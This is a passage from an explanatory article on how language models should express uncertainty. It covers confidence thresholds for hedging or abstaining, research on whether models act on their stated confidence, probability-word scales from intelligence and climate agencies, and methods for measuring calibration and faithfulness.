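a flat answer beats hedging when p/(1 − p) > (W − w)/(1 − r)

If a brief, specific hedge barely reduces the value of a right answer (r = 0.95), then at ordinary stakes the model should answer flatly only when it has at least a 97% chance of being right. If hedging halves the value of a right answer, that threshold falls to 75%. If the hedge is so vague that a right answer is worth only 0.1, hedging is never the best choice, and the model should decline below 67% and answer flatly above it.

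A model can sometimes avoid hedging by making a less specific claim. Suppose a model is asked repeatedly when the composer died and answers 1912 in 70% of its attempts and 1913 in another 20%, and that these shares are accurate probabilities. "1912 or 1913" then has a 90% chance of being right, which is high enough to state flatly at ordinary stakes, though it is less informative than a single year. OpenAI recommends something similar for numbers. If a model is asked how many species of megafauna (very large animals) died out in the last ice age and isn't sure, OpenAI says it should answer "over 100" or "100-150", and treats an unqualified "127" as a violation.

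All of this requires a reasonably accurate p. A model that is 95% confident but has only a 70% chance of being right will answer flatly and average 0.10 points, when hedging would have averaged 0.41. At high stakes the same model will hedge, because 95% falls between the 86% and 99% thresholds, and it will average −0.94 points, when declining to answer would have scored 0. A 99% threshold is also very hard to apply, because a developer needs hundreds of checked answers to tell whether "99%" means 99% or only 96%.

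### When to ask or search instead

A model might be able to resolve a doubt with a search or a question, instead of only telling the user about it in a hedge. OpenAI tells its models to fill gaps from context or trusted outside sources first, and to ask the user only if uncertainty remains. The user usually waits a few seconds for a search, but has to read, think and type to answer a question.

Searching helps most when the information exists but the model lacks it or has an old version. In OpenAI's example about the population of Paraguay, the model searches the web in the approved reply and gives an estimate of 6,972,807, dated January 2025. In the rejected reply, it presents the 2022 census figure of 6,109,644 as current, though that figure is probably out of date. A hedge such as "I think it's about 6.1 million" would have left the user to look up a number that the model could have found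 itself.

The ordinary-stakes values give a rough estimate of how much a search is worth. When a model has a 70% chance of being right about the composer's year, a hedged answer is worth 0.41 points. If a search finds a reliable page and raises that chance to 97%, a flat answer is worth 0.91, so the search gains 0.50. If only half of such searches find anything useful, the average gain is 0.25. A model that starts at 97% and could reach 99% would gain 0.06, which may not justify even a short wait.

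Ambiguous requests are different because the user knows the missing fact. OpenAI still prefers an educated guess in many of these cases. If a user asks for popular colleges in Rochester, the model should list those in Rochester, New York, and invite the user to say if they meant another Rochester. OpenAI treats asking "New York or Minnesota?" first as a violation. But if the user asks for the roster of "the giants", the model should ask whether they mean the baseball team in San Francisco, the American football team in New York or the baseball team in Tokyo. If it has a stored note that the user follows the San Francisco team, it should answer for that team without asking.

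The difference comes from how often the user has to do extra work. A question costs the user a reply every time. A stated assumption costs a reply only when the assumption is wrong, but then the user has also read an answer they didn't need. Let c be the cost of replying, d the extra cost of the wrong answer, and p the chance that the guess about the user's meaning is right. Guessing is better when:

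(1 − p)(c + d) < c

Suppose having to reply is 1 unit of trouble for the user and getting a wrong answer is 2. A wrong guess then causes 3 units, because the user gets a wrong answer and has to reply to correct it. If the model is 80% sure which Rochester the user means, guessing causes 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 units on average, which is less than the 1 unit caused by asking, so it should guess. If it is 40% sure which Giants the user means, guessing causes 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 units on average, so it should ask.

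This comparison assumes that the user will notice a wrong guess. Someone who wanted colleges in Minnesota will see that the list is for New York, but someone who can't identify a pill won't know that the model has named the wrong one. In OpenAI's example, a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the medicine is for. The model should say that it can't read the label and ask for the name. Answering "It looks like ibuprofen" is a violation, and so is "I can't answer that", because one short reply from the user would solve the problem. If a wrong guess about the pill is 100 times as bad as making the user reply, guessing is worthwhile only when the model is more than 99% confident.

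The model can sometimes answer and ask at the same time. OpenAI suggests starting on the task while asking about the details, where possible, and telling the user what information would improve the result. It also recognises that questions don't suit every setting. If a developer asks for code in another programming language and wants only valid code back, a question about where the code will run could break the program that receives the reply. The model should pick a sensible option and state it in a comment in the code.

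Asking a question doesn't help when the model lacks the knowledge to answer. If a search also fails, or if nobody knows the answer, the model must either hedge or say "I don't know".

### Confidence targets

Telling a model to answer only if it knows gives it no clear confidence threshold to apply, since the instruction doesn't specify whether a 30% guess counts as knowing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for a person's birthday and telling it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

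Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, t, in the instructions for a test. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The penalty makes t the break-even point. Answering pays on average when:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying both sides by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0. The pt terms cancel, leaving p > t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 for 75%, 9 for 90% and 99 for 99%. The flat answers in the invented example had a penalty of 2 points, which corresponds to a target of 67%, the level above which a flat answer scored better than silence.

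Many tests give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", which amounts to a confidence target of 0%, so any guess is worth making. An explicit target makes declining sensible when a model isn't sure. It also lets one test cover different situations, with a low target for a pub quiz and a high one for drug doses.

The scheme is simpler than real conversation because a model can only answer or decline. "Probably 1912, but check" gets the same score as "1912". *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) makes the related criticism that penalty schemes ignore the probability a model gives to the options it didn't choose. One model might put 60% on the right option and 40% on "I don't know", while another puts the same 60% on the right option but 40% on a wrong one. Both pick the right answer and earn the same point, though the second model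 is much closer to misleading someone. The paper proposes a score that uses the whole distribution to tell these cases apart.

### Whether models act on their confidence

Putting a target in the instructions works only if the model's confidence affects whether it answers. Two studies from 2026 tested this, and their results appear to conflict.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, ran a four-phase experiment with 1,000 factual questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. Each question had four options, and in the first phase the models had to choose one. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen answer, adjusted to match accuracy on separate questions, and asked each model to rate its confidence in words. GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly.

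In the second phase, the models could also choose a fifth option, not answering. Every question had a correct answer, but the instructions warned that some might not and that it was better to be safe than sorry. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions and was much more likely to decline when its first-phase confidence had been low. It was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of about 77%, which would be the ideal threshold if a wrong answer lost about 3.3 points. Confidence had roughly ten times as much influence on the choice as the question's difficulty, its subject matter or how easily a search could find relevant text.

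That influence was far from complete. GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%, even though its first-phase confidence separated right answers from wrong ones very well (an AUROC of 0.90). Declining whenever that confidence fell below a strict cut-off should have raised accuracy much more. Declining also reduced the share of all questions that the model got right by 33.7 percentage points, but the share it got wrong by only 22.9. The option to decline therefore improved the total score only if the penalty for a wrong answer was more than about 1.5 times the credit for a right one.

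In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence affects how often a model declines to answer, using Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 27B. They averaged the model's activations on 25 high-confidence questions and subtracted the average for 25 low-confidence ones. They then added or subtracted the difference while the model responded to new questions. Gemma declined 66.5% of questions when pushed towards low confidence and 7.0% when pushed towards high confidence. They attribute about two thirds of the effect to changes in confidence and about a quarter to changes in how the model used that confidence.

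The steering result is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers picked the 25 questions for each group by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for declining, so the pattern they extracted could represent a tendency to answer as well as a belief about being right. The split into thirds and quarters has a similar problem, because its measure of "confidence" includes the probability of declining, which is very nearly the behaviour that confidence is supposed to explain.

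In the fourth phase, Kumaran and colleagues gave the models an explicit threshold, from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. Each model had to judge its chance of being right without writing it down, answer if that chance was above the threshold, and otherwise ask for help. Both the stated threshold and the model's confidence strongly affected how often it declined, but so did the wording of the instructions. With the original wording, Gemma declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma decline every question at a threshold of 100%. They also left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it had declined only 4% of questions in the second phase.

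Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models the penalty for a mistake instead of a confidence threshold. A right answer earned 1 point, declining earned 0 and a wrong answer lost λ points, with λ as high as 100. The break-even probability is λ/(1 + λ), which is Kalai and colleagues' rule rearranged to give the threshold from the penalty. A model should therefore answer only if its chance of being right is above about 91% when the penalty is 10, or about 99% when it is 100.

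The models hardly responded. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of extremely hard expert questions, they went on answering nearly everything as the penalty rose, and their stated confidence stayed about the same too. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues then took the decision away from the models and applied the break-even rule to the confidence each one had stated. This table shows four of the ten models they tested on the exam, with scores averaged over penalties of 10 or more and scaled so that different penalties are comparable:

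| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with the model deciding | Score with the rule applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning mode | 0.76 | −0.61 | −0.03 |

The rule improved every model's score, but all ten still scored below zero, and a model that declined every question would have scored zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that models often have accurate information about their own uncertainty but fail to use it. Their results on this exam also suggest that the models' stated confidence was far too high. The average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 47 to 85 percentage points across the ten models.

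The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they tested different abilities. Kumaran and colleagues showed that models tend to decline the questions they are least sure about, and that some of them can follow a threshold given as a percentage. Wang and colleagues required models to work out a threshold from the costs and then apply it, which the models failed to do. A model could easily pass the first test and fail the second. The first study also advised models that it was better to be safe than sorry and searched for a prompt that worked on Gemma, while the second did nothing comparable. Finally, the first study excluded Llama, which behaved much like the models in the second.

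The difference in how the studies measured confidence probably matters less. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's decisions might match some internal probability better than they match its stated confidence. But Kumaran and colleagues found that confidence expressed in words also helped predict when a model would decline, even though it was worse at predicting whether the answer was right. Researchers could test how much the form of the instruction matters by giving the same models the same questions twice, once with a penalty of 9 points and once with a threshold of 90%, because the ideal decisions would be identical.

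In a June 2026 follow-up, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran found that a model's stated confidence was a much better predictor of whether it would later stand by an answer or decline than of whether the answer was right. The pattern appeared in four ordinary models and in four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In one test, the model's internal state after answering contained information about whether it would decline, before anyone had offered it the option. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence is better understood as readiness to commit to an answer, while adjusted token probabilities are more closely tied to correctness.

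On that reading, "I'm 90% sure" is partly a forecast that the model will answer. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that higher penalties changed neither the models' stated confidence nor their decisions. A developer who needs a threshold enforced should therefore not rely on the model to do it. It is safer to estimate the chance of being right from token probabilities or repeated answers, check that estimate against questions with known answers, and have ordinary code compare it with the threshold.

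## Choosing words that match the model's confidence

Once a developer has decided that a model should hedge an answer, the next question is which phrase it should use. "Probably", "I think" and "possibly" all weaken a claim, but readers disagree about how much each one weakens it. Government analysts faced this problem decades before chatbots existed.

### What probability words mean to readers

In 1951, CIA analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet Union would attack Yugoslavia that year. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who helped run the office responsible, took the phrase to mean a chance of about 65%. His colleagues on the office's board gave figures from 20% to 80%. Collins quotes this Harvard Business Review account in *Words of estimative probability*.

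In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) proposed that the CIA assign fixed probability ranges to a few phrases. In his scale, which Econlib (2015) reproduces, "probable" means 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certainly not" means 7%, give or take about 5. No phrase covers a 15% chance, which is too high for "almost certainly not" and too low for "probably not" (30%, give or take about 10).

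According to a note on the CIA's archived copy of Kent's essay, his efforts to put numbers on such judgements "did not prevail". The 2007 US intelligence estimate on Iran, which cyberwar.nl (2012) quotes, explained only that "probably", "likely", "very likely" and "almost certainly" all meant a greater than even chance. US agencies later assigned numbers to such terms in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), their standards for analysts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has its own fixed scale.

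| Phrase | Kent | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain, virtually certain | 87–99% | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely, highly likely | 87–99% | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely, probable | 63–87% | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| About even | 40–60% | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely, probably not | 20–40% | 20–45% | 0–33% |

A 60% chance is "likely" under the US intelligence rules and "about as likely as not" under the IPCC's. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". Unlike readers of an intelligence report, readers of a chatbot's answer have no scale to look up.

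Without a shared scale, some words work better than others. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark's survey published by the CIA, found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and some equivalents, but much disagreement on other expressions. "Possible" is an especially poor choice because it is literally true of anything with a 1% to 99% chance.

The University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words* (2019) repeated the exercise online, mostly with undergraduates, and compared their typical answers with Kent's ranges. Although it covers only 18 phrases and a little over 120 people, it has become a standard reference for AI researchers, who use it to check whether a model's scores for hedges match how people interpret them.

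### Words or percentages

Percentages give readers a scale that words lack. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, though, models should use ordinary language unless the user asks for a number. One reason to prefer words is that a percentage can suggest a measurement that nobody made. Yona and colleagues also point out that people tend to find words more intuitive, and that words can convey where the doubt comes from. For example, a reader can tell what to check from "I think so, but my information is from 2023" but not from "72%".

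Numbers are better than words when the reader has to weigh one cost against another. Suppose a user can buy a non-refundable train ticket to a meeting for £100 or a refundable one for £120. The refundable ticket costs £20 more if the meeting goes ahead and saves £100 if it doesn't, so it is the better choice when the chance of cancellation is above 20/120, or about 17%. The user should therefore buy it if the meeting has a 70% chance of going ahead, but not if the chance is 90%. "Likely" covers both cases on the IPCC's scale. "Probably, I'd say about 70%" takes only a few more words and lets the user choose between the tickets, provided the 70% comes from a tested method.

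### Giving hedges a number

To check whether a hedge fits, researchers first need to convert it to a number. The methods in earlier sections did this with a fixed phrase list or a second language model as a judge. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, built a larger reference set from human ratings. They asked four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, to answer 200 factual questions at five levels of confidence, from high to completely uncertain. They drew 10,000 of the 40,000 resulting sentences, and five paid online workers rated each one from 0 to 100.

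They then trained a small language model to predict the ratings. On the final test set, its typical error (root mean squared error) was about 7 points. GPT-5's was about 14 points with a simple scoring prompt and about 17 with the prompt from Yona and colleagues' 2024 study. The small model also scored a whole question set in about a second, at almost no cost, while GPT-5 took over ten minutes.

The researchers' filtering of the ratings makes the 7-point error look better than it is. They identified workers who reliably gave a zero to refusals such as "I can't answer that". For each of the five levels, they averaged those workers' ratings and discarded every rating more than one standard deviation from that average. They kept 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings, or about 26%. If all the workers had rated sentences as the reliable ones did, and their ratings had followed a bell curve, roughly 68%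 would have remained. Some of the discarded ratings were careless, but others probably came from people who read the phrase differently.

The filter also removed sentences whose ratings fell outside the band for the confidence level they were written to express, such as a sentence meant to express moderate confidence that most readers thought sounded doubtful. The final test set has 1,622 sentences, of which 988 express moderate confidence and only 64 high confidence. The small model is therefore good at predicting the average reading of phrases that people agree on.

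A single average also hides disagreement that matters to a writer. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, give each hedge a whole distribution of readings instead. They collected hedges from three recent models, had another model insert each one into a range of statements, and had a group of models score how confident each statement sounded. They then fitted a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β:

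average reading = α/(α + β)

agreement = α + β

Two invented phrases, one with α = 14 and β = 6 and the other with α = 1.4 and β = 0.6, both have an average reading of 0.70. The standard deviation is 0.10 for the first and 0.26 for the second, so a fair number of readers would take the second to mean less than an even chance. The first is clearly the better way to express 70%.

Yeh and colleagues use the list to rewrite answers. Their program starts from a target distribution, finds the hedges with a similar average, picks those whose full distributions are closest to the target, and passes them to a language model that edits the sentence. The list's weakness is that all its scores come from models, so the spread for a phrase shows how much models disagree about it. Models also share some misreadings, such as assigning too high a probability to "unlikely". Human ratings of the same phrases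 would make the list much more trustworthy. Yeh and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean how little the truth would surprise a reader who had believed the hedge, which differs from its meaning in most of this literature.

### Finding a word for a known probability

The reverse task is to start with a number and pick a phrase. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models on this task in July 2026. Each prompt described a prediction, such as the chance of a catastrophic flood next year, and listed 100 risk estimates like 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12. The model had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain".

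The likelihood of an event is separate from the certainty of the prediction. If 100 estimates of the event's probability are all close to 0.10, the event is unlikely and the prediction is fairly certain. If they range from 0.01 to 0.60, the event may still be unlikely, but the prediction is too uncertain to rely on.

The calibration score measured whether a model used stronger phrases for higher values, with a deduction for phrases it never used. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 on likelihood and always gave the same phrase for the same input. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues compared its choices with expert ranges, including the IPCC's, and found an average error of only 0.08. The next best model, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.78 on likelihood, and most of the small models did much worse.

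GPT-5.4 scored 0.37 on certainty, and no model scored above 0.40. The models nearly always chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain". They did no better when given the most likely value and the effective sample size, which left them nothing to calculate.

The low certainty scores overstate the models' weakness. Even the least certain predictions in the test had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so "completely uncertain" was not the right phrase for any input, but the deduction still penalised models for not using it. By the same formula, a model that picked among all seven phrases at random would score about 0.5, higher than any of the nine models tested. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored the phrases against the spread of the estimates instead of the sample size, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. This is still well below its likelihood score, so some of the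 weakness is real.

The likelihood result matters more for everyday hedging. At least one recent model can turn a given probability into a sensible phrase. Doing this with their own confidence is a harder test for models, because no one gives them the probability.

### Scoring an answer for faithfulness

For an answer with n claims, where dᵢ is the decisiveness of a claim (how certain it sounds) and cᵢ is the model's internal confidence in it, faithfulness is one minus the average gap:

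faithfulness = 1 − (|d₁ − c₁| + |d₂ − c₂| + … + |dₙ − cₙ|)/n

Say a user asks about an obscure composer and the model replies with three sentences.

| Sentence | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He was a Belgian composer." | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| "He died in 1912." | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| "He may have taught in Ghent." | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The gaps add up to 0.55 and average 0.18, so the answer's faithfulness is about 0.82, even though the date is badly overstated. The sentence giving the date sounds nearly certain, but 12 of 20 further answers from the model would contradict it. Changing it to "I'm not sure when he died, though 1912 is my best guess" might lower its decisiveness to 0.40, which would raise the score to 0.98. The other two sentences should stay as they are.

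The average can hide a bad sentence even more in a longer answer. If the model added seven obvious claims with perfectly matched wording, the answer's score would rise to 0.95 (one minus 0.55/10), even though the gap for the date would be just as large. Developers should look at the size and direction of the largest gap as well as the average.

### How faithful models are

Yona and colleagues first applied this measure in 2024, to five models from OpenAI and Google. They used questions about obscure people and things (from PopQA) and questions that people had typed into Google, excluding ambiguous ones so that any uncertainty came from the model. None of the models hedged when given an ordinary prompt, although some were often uncertain.

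To compare models fairly, the researchers sorted the answers into ten bands of internal confidence and gave each band equal weight. A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5 under this weighting, because its faithfulness equals its internal confidence, which averages 0.5 across the bands. Scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.57 with the ordinary prompt. An instruction to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, but the same model reached only 0.59 on the Google questions. The models often hedged answers they were confident in and gave uncertain ones without hedging.

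*MetaFaith* extended the test to 16 models and ten sets of questions, from trivia to maths, with up to 1,000 questions from each. It compared a plain prompt with four short instructions to express uncertainty. This table shows average scores for some of the models, using whichever prompt worked best on each set of questions for the last column:

| Model | Plain prompt | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|
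| GPT-4o mini | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.37 | 0.50 |

Asking for hedges helped, but the exact wording of the request made little difference. Larger models did only slightly better, and harder questions didn't reliably lead to less faithful answers. The benchmark's longer prompts, which ask a model to reflect on its own certainty, worked better than these short requests.

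A model that gave every claim a decisiveness of 0.5, whatever its confidence, would score 0.75, because its average gap across the ten bands would be 0.25. That is higher than every score in the benchmark's main results, including the best prompt on the easiest set, yet readers couldn't use its hedges to tell which claims to check. The usual comparison with 0.5 therefore makes a score of 0.6 look better than it is, and a rise in the score may only mean that a model hedges more often.

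A better sign of useful hedging is whether decisiveness rises and falls with confidence. *MetaFaith* also reports the correlation between a model's average decisiveness and its average confidence on each set of questions. For 14 of the 16 models, the correlation was between −0.22 and 0.23, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking. The highest, 0.65, was for a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had not been trained as a chatbot.

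Very low scores in the benchmark also need careful interpretation. A model whose wording ignores its confidence can't average less than 0.5 across ten equally weighted bands, but Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.00 on one set, and GPT-4o mini scored only 0.10 on the same set with its best prompt. Probably almost all of the answers fell into one or two confidence bands and the empty bands counted as zero, since a perfect match in a single band would give exactly 0.10. The same problem may explain why two methods designed to match confidence to accuracy seemed to cut faithfulness from between 0.5 and 0.6 to between 0.10 and 0.29. *MetaFaith* takes this drop as evidence that matching confidence to accuracy can conflict with faithfulness, which may be true, but such low scores are weak support for it.

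The decisiveness scores are also rough. In *MetaFaith*'s checks, the judge model's scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.67. Scores from the 2024 study's prompt correlated at only 0.21 in the short-answer check, so small differences between the 2024 scores probably mean very little.

### Whether a model's hedges have a stable meaning

A model could use hedges oddly and still be useful, as long as each hedge meant roughly the same thing every time. If it wrote "perhaps" whenever it was 90% sure, people would underestimate its confidence, but a developer who knew this could translate "perhaps" into something stronger.

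In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) calculated how often each of seven models was right on one set of questions when its answers contained a particular phrase. If answers with "fairly certain" were right 80% of the time, for example, they took 80% as the phrase's value and checked whether it held on other questions.

The average calibration error was 8 percentage points when the new questions came from the same source and 18 when they came from a different one. The seven sources ranged from school maths to medicine and law. Asking the models for a percentage gave an error of 17 points. The researchers fitted the phrases to known answers from the same source but used the percentages without adjustment, so the 8-point figure doesn't show that words work better than numbers.

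The values also changed with the difficulty of the questions. A phrase's accuracy on a given source correlated with the model's overall accuracy there, at 0.76 on average, so "fairly certain" mostly meant "about as accurate as usual on this kind of question". The ranking of phrases by accuracy was even less stable, with an average correlation of 0.21 between sources. A phrase that marked a model's most accurate answers in medicine could mark less accurate ones in law.

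The phrases may still track the model's internal confidence, which may itself be wrong. In May 2026, Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether the phrases track that confidence, using 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They told each model to use at most one hedge per sentence, and measured its confidence in each sentence by checking whether further sampled answers contradicted it. The value of a hedge such as "I think" was the model's average confidence in the sentences that contained it.

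Liu and Cohan treated the absence of a hedge as one more phrase. This turned out to matter a great deal when they compared how each model ranked its phrases on different sets of questions:

| Model | Error, same question set | Error, different set | Ranking agreement | Ranking agreement, hedges only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
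| Qwen3-4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |

Most of the models ranked their phrases fairly consistently, but largely because the position of unhedged sentences was stable. When only the hedges were compared, the rankings were much less consistent in four of these five models. A developer can therefore learn something from whether a model hedged, but much less from whether it chose "probably" or "perhaps".

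The problem persists in newer and larger models. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 on the same set of questions to 0.26 on a different one. Gemini 3.1 Pro had some of the smallest errors, at 0.08 and 0.12, but only because all its phrases went with similar levels of confidence. If every hedge means about 90%, its meaning is easy to predict, but readers learn little from which hedge the model chose.

These results fit with GPT-5.4's success at choosing phrases for flood and cancer risks. A model can choose suitable words for a given probability and still fail to match its wording to its own confidence. This explanation is tentative because the tests used different models and tasks, but it suggests estimating a model's confidence separately from the text it writes, then using that number to choose the wording.

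Since readers can't distinguish fine shades of likelihood, a few levels are enough. This scheme roughly follows Kent's ranges:

| Estimated chance of being right | Wording |
|---|---|
| Above 90% | "He died in 1912." |
| 60% to 90% | "He probably died in 1912." |
| 40% to 60% | "He may have died in 1912, but it's only about an even chance." |
| Below 40% | "I don't know when he died. 1912 would be a guess." |

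The top and bottom boundaries are close to the ordinary-stakes thresholds from the previous section, where a flat answer was best above 88% and silence was best below 38%. Both boundaries should be higher when a mistake would do more harm.

### Hedging a long answer claim by claim

Long answers usually mix solid claims with shaky ones. Kent opens his essay with a briefing officer who handles this well. The officer states flatly that there is a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, then says it is "almost certainly" military and that the other side may possibly extend it. He gives each statement its own level of certainty, so the listener knows that the airfield exists even though its purpose is slightly uncertain.

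Yona and colleagues give a similar example about Barack Obama. The model states that he is an American politician and hedges only the year of his birth, adding, "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure."

Many chatbots instead attach one warning to the whole answer, such as "Some of these details may be inaccurate." Suppose this lowers the decisiveness of all three sentences about the Belgian composer to 0.50. The gaps become 0.40, 0.10 and 0, which gives a faithfulness score of 0.83, compared with 0.82 for the original answer and 0.98 for hedging only the date. The reader is hardly better off, because they now doubt the composer's nationality, which the model was confident about, and still can't tell that the date is the weakest claim.

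To do this automatically, a developer can score each claim in the draft and reword those with the largest gaps. The score can be too low for details that most of the sampled answers leave out, because *MetaFaith* counts an answer that neither supports nor contradicts a claim as half a contradiction. If 2 of 20 biographies mention that the composer taught in Ghent and the other 18 don't discuss his teaching, the claim's confidence is 1 − (18 × 0.5)/20 = 0.55. But the model may be confident about Ghent and rarely mention it. Asking "Where did he teach?" 20 times and scoring those answers is safer.

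Claims can also depend on one another. If the model writes that the composer died in 1912 at the age of 61, a mistake in the year probably makes the age wrong too. Hedging both would suggest two separate doubts. "He probably died in 1912, which would make him 61" hedges the year and shows that the age follows from it. If all the dates in a biography are uncertain, one sentence saying so is clearer than a "probably" in front of each one.

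### Making a less specific claim

Widening a claim, as with "1912 or 1913" in the previous section, can remove the need for a hedge. Suppose the 20 further answers about the composer's death give 1912 eight times, 1913 five times, 1915 three times, and 1911 and 1924 twice each. The model's confidence in 1912 is 0.40, but 18 of the 20 answers fall between 1910 and 1919. "He died in the 1910s" has an internal confidence of 0.90, so the model can state it plainly. That is a complete answer for a reader who only wants to know whether he lived through the Second World War.

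In 2025, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme turned this idea into a procedure in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*. They sample 100 answers to a question, group those that mean the same, and start with the most common group. They then add the other groups one at a time, closest in meaning first. If the most common answer to when Brexit happened is 2020, the procedure adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often than 2019, because "2019 or 2020" is easier to describe. At each step, a language model writes a claim that covers the chosen answers and excludes the rest.

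The remaining choice is how many of the 100 answers a claim should cover. Covering more makes the claim safer but vaguer. Jiang and colleagues try different levels of coverage on questions with known answers and use a statistical test to find those that keep the error rate below a chosen limit. The "conformal" in the name comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods for building sets of answers that contain the right one with a chosen probability. The guarantee applies to the average error rate on similar questions, not to any single answer, and it may fail if users ask about different subjects.

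In one example, the model's most common answer for the birthplace of the performer Pepi Litman was Kyiv, which was wrong. The next version, "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", was also wrong. The claim became true only without the region, as a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine.

On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4, these vaguer answers let Llama 3 8B beat GPT-4o, a much larger model that got 38% right. The comparison is uneven because GPT-4o had to name the exact fact, while Llama was marked right for any relevant claim consistent with the truth. It is more useful to compare vaguer answers with abstention. When Jiang and colleagues matched the two approaches on how much they departed from the original answers, making claims less specific produced a higher share of true answers than declining the least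 certain questions, and it gave every user some answer.

An answer can be true but too vague to be useful. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a model that wrongly believes Los Angeles is the largest city in the United States, and could answer "a coastal city" instead. That answer is true, because the largest city, New York, is on the coast, but it would satisfy hardly anyone who asked the question. The researchers' measure of how much information an answer adds fell steadily as the claims became safer.

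The approach works best when the plausible answers lie close together on some natural scale, as dates, quantities and places often do. If the composer's sampled dates had been 1912 and 1961, "in the 20th century" would be true but much less helpful than "either 1912 or 1961; I can't tell which". The approach works badly for names. In a manual check of 55 rewritten claims, Jiang and colleagues had to drop two about people because they depended on judgements such as whether a surname was "traditional".

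Asking models to be less specific is also not enough. When Yona and colleagues told models to match the level of detail to what they knew, the faithfulness scores stayed between 0.51 and 0.54. This is partly because of how the score is calculated. Models have higher internal confidence in vaguer claims, which moves those claims into a higher band, but the score gives every band equal weight and so doesn't reflect the move. Developers who want to know whether vaguer claims help should also track the unweighted average, which does reflect it.

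Training a model to match a requested confidence level works better than only prompting it. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 3,800 examples of rewritten claims, then used it to rewrite individual claims in biographies at four levels of required confidence, from "guess" to "certain". Wikipedia supported a larger share of the rewritten claims, and the trained versions followed the requested level more closely than the original model did. A developer can therefore fix an uncertain sentence in a long answer by making it less specific or by stating the doubt. "He died in the 1910s" is enough for a reader who wants the outline of a life, but someone who needs the exact year is better served by "probably 1912, but check".

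## Measuring whether confidence matches accuracy

If a model makes a claim with 70% confidence, the claim should turn out false about 30% of the time, so nobody can judge a hedge from a single answer. A developer has to collect many answers and count. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Give the model questions with known answers, and record its confidence in each answer. If it hedges in words, convert the words to numbers.
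2. Mark every answer right or wrong, ignoring the confidence.
3. Group the answers by confidence.
4. Compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, uses three levels of confidence and gets 68 answers right:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 34 | 85% | 10 points |
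| 75% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 15 points |
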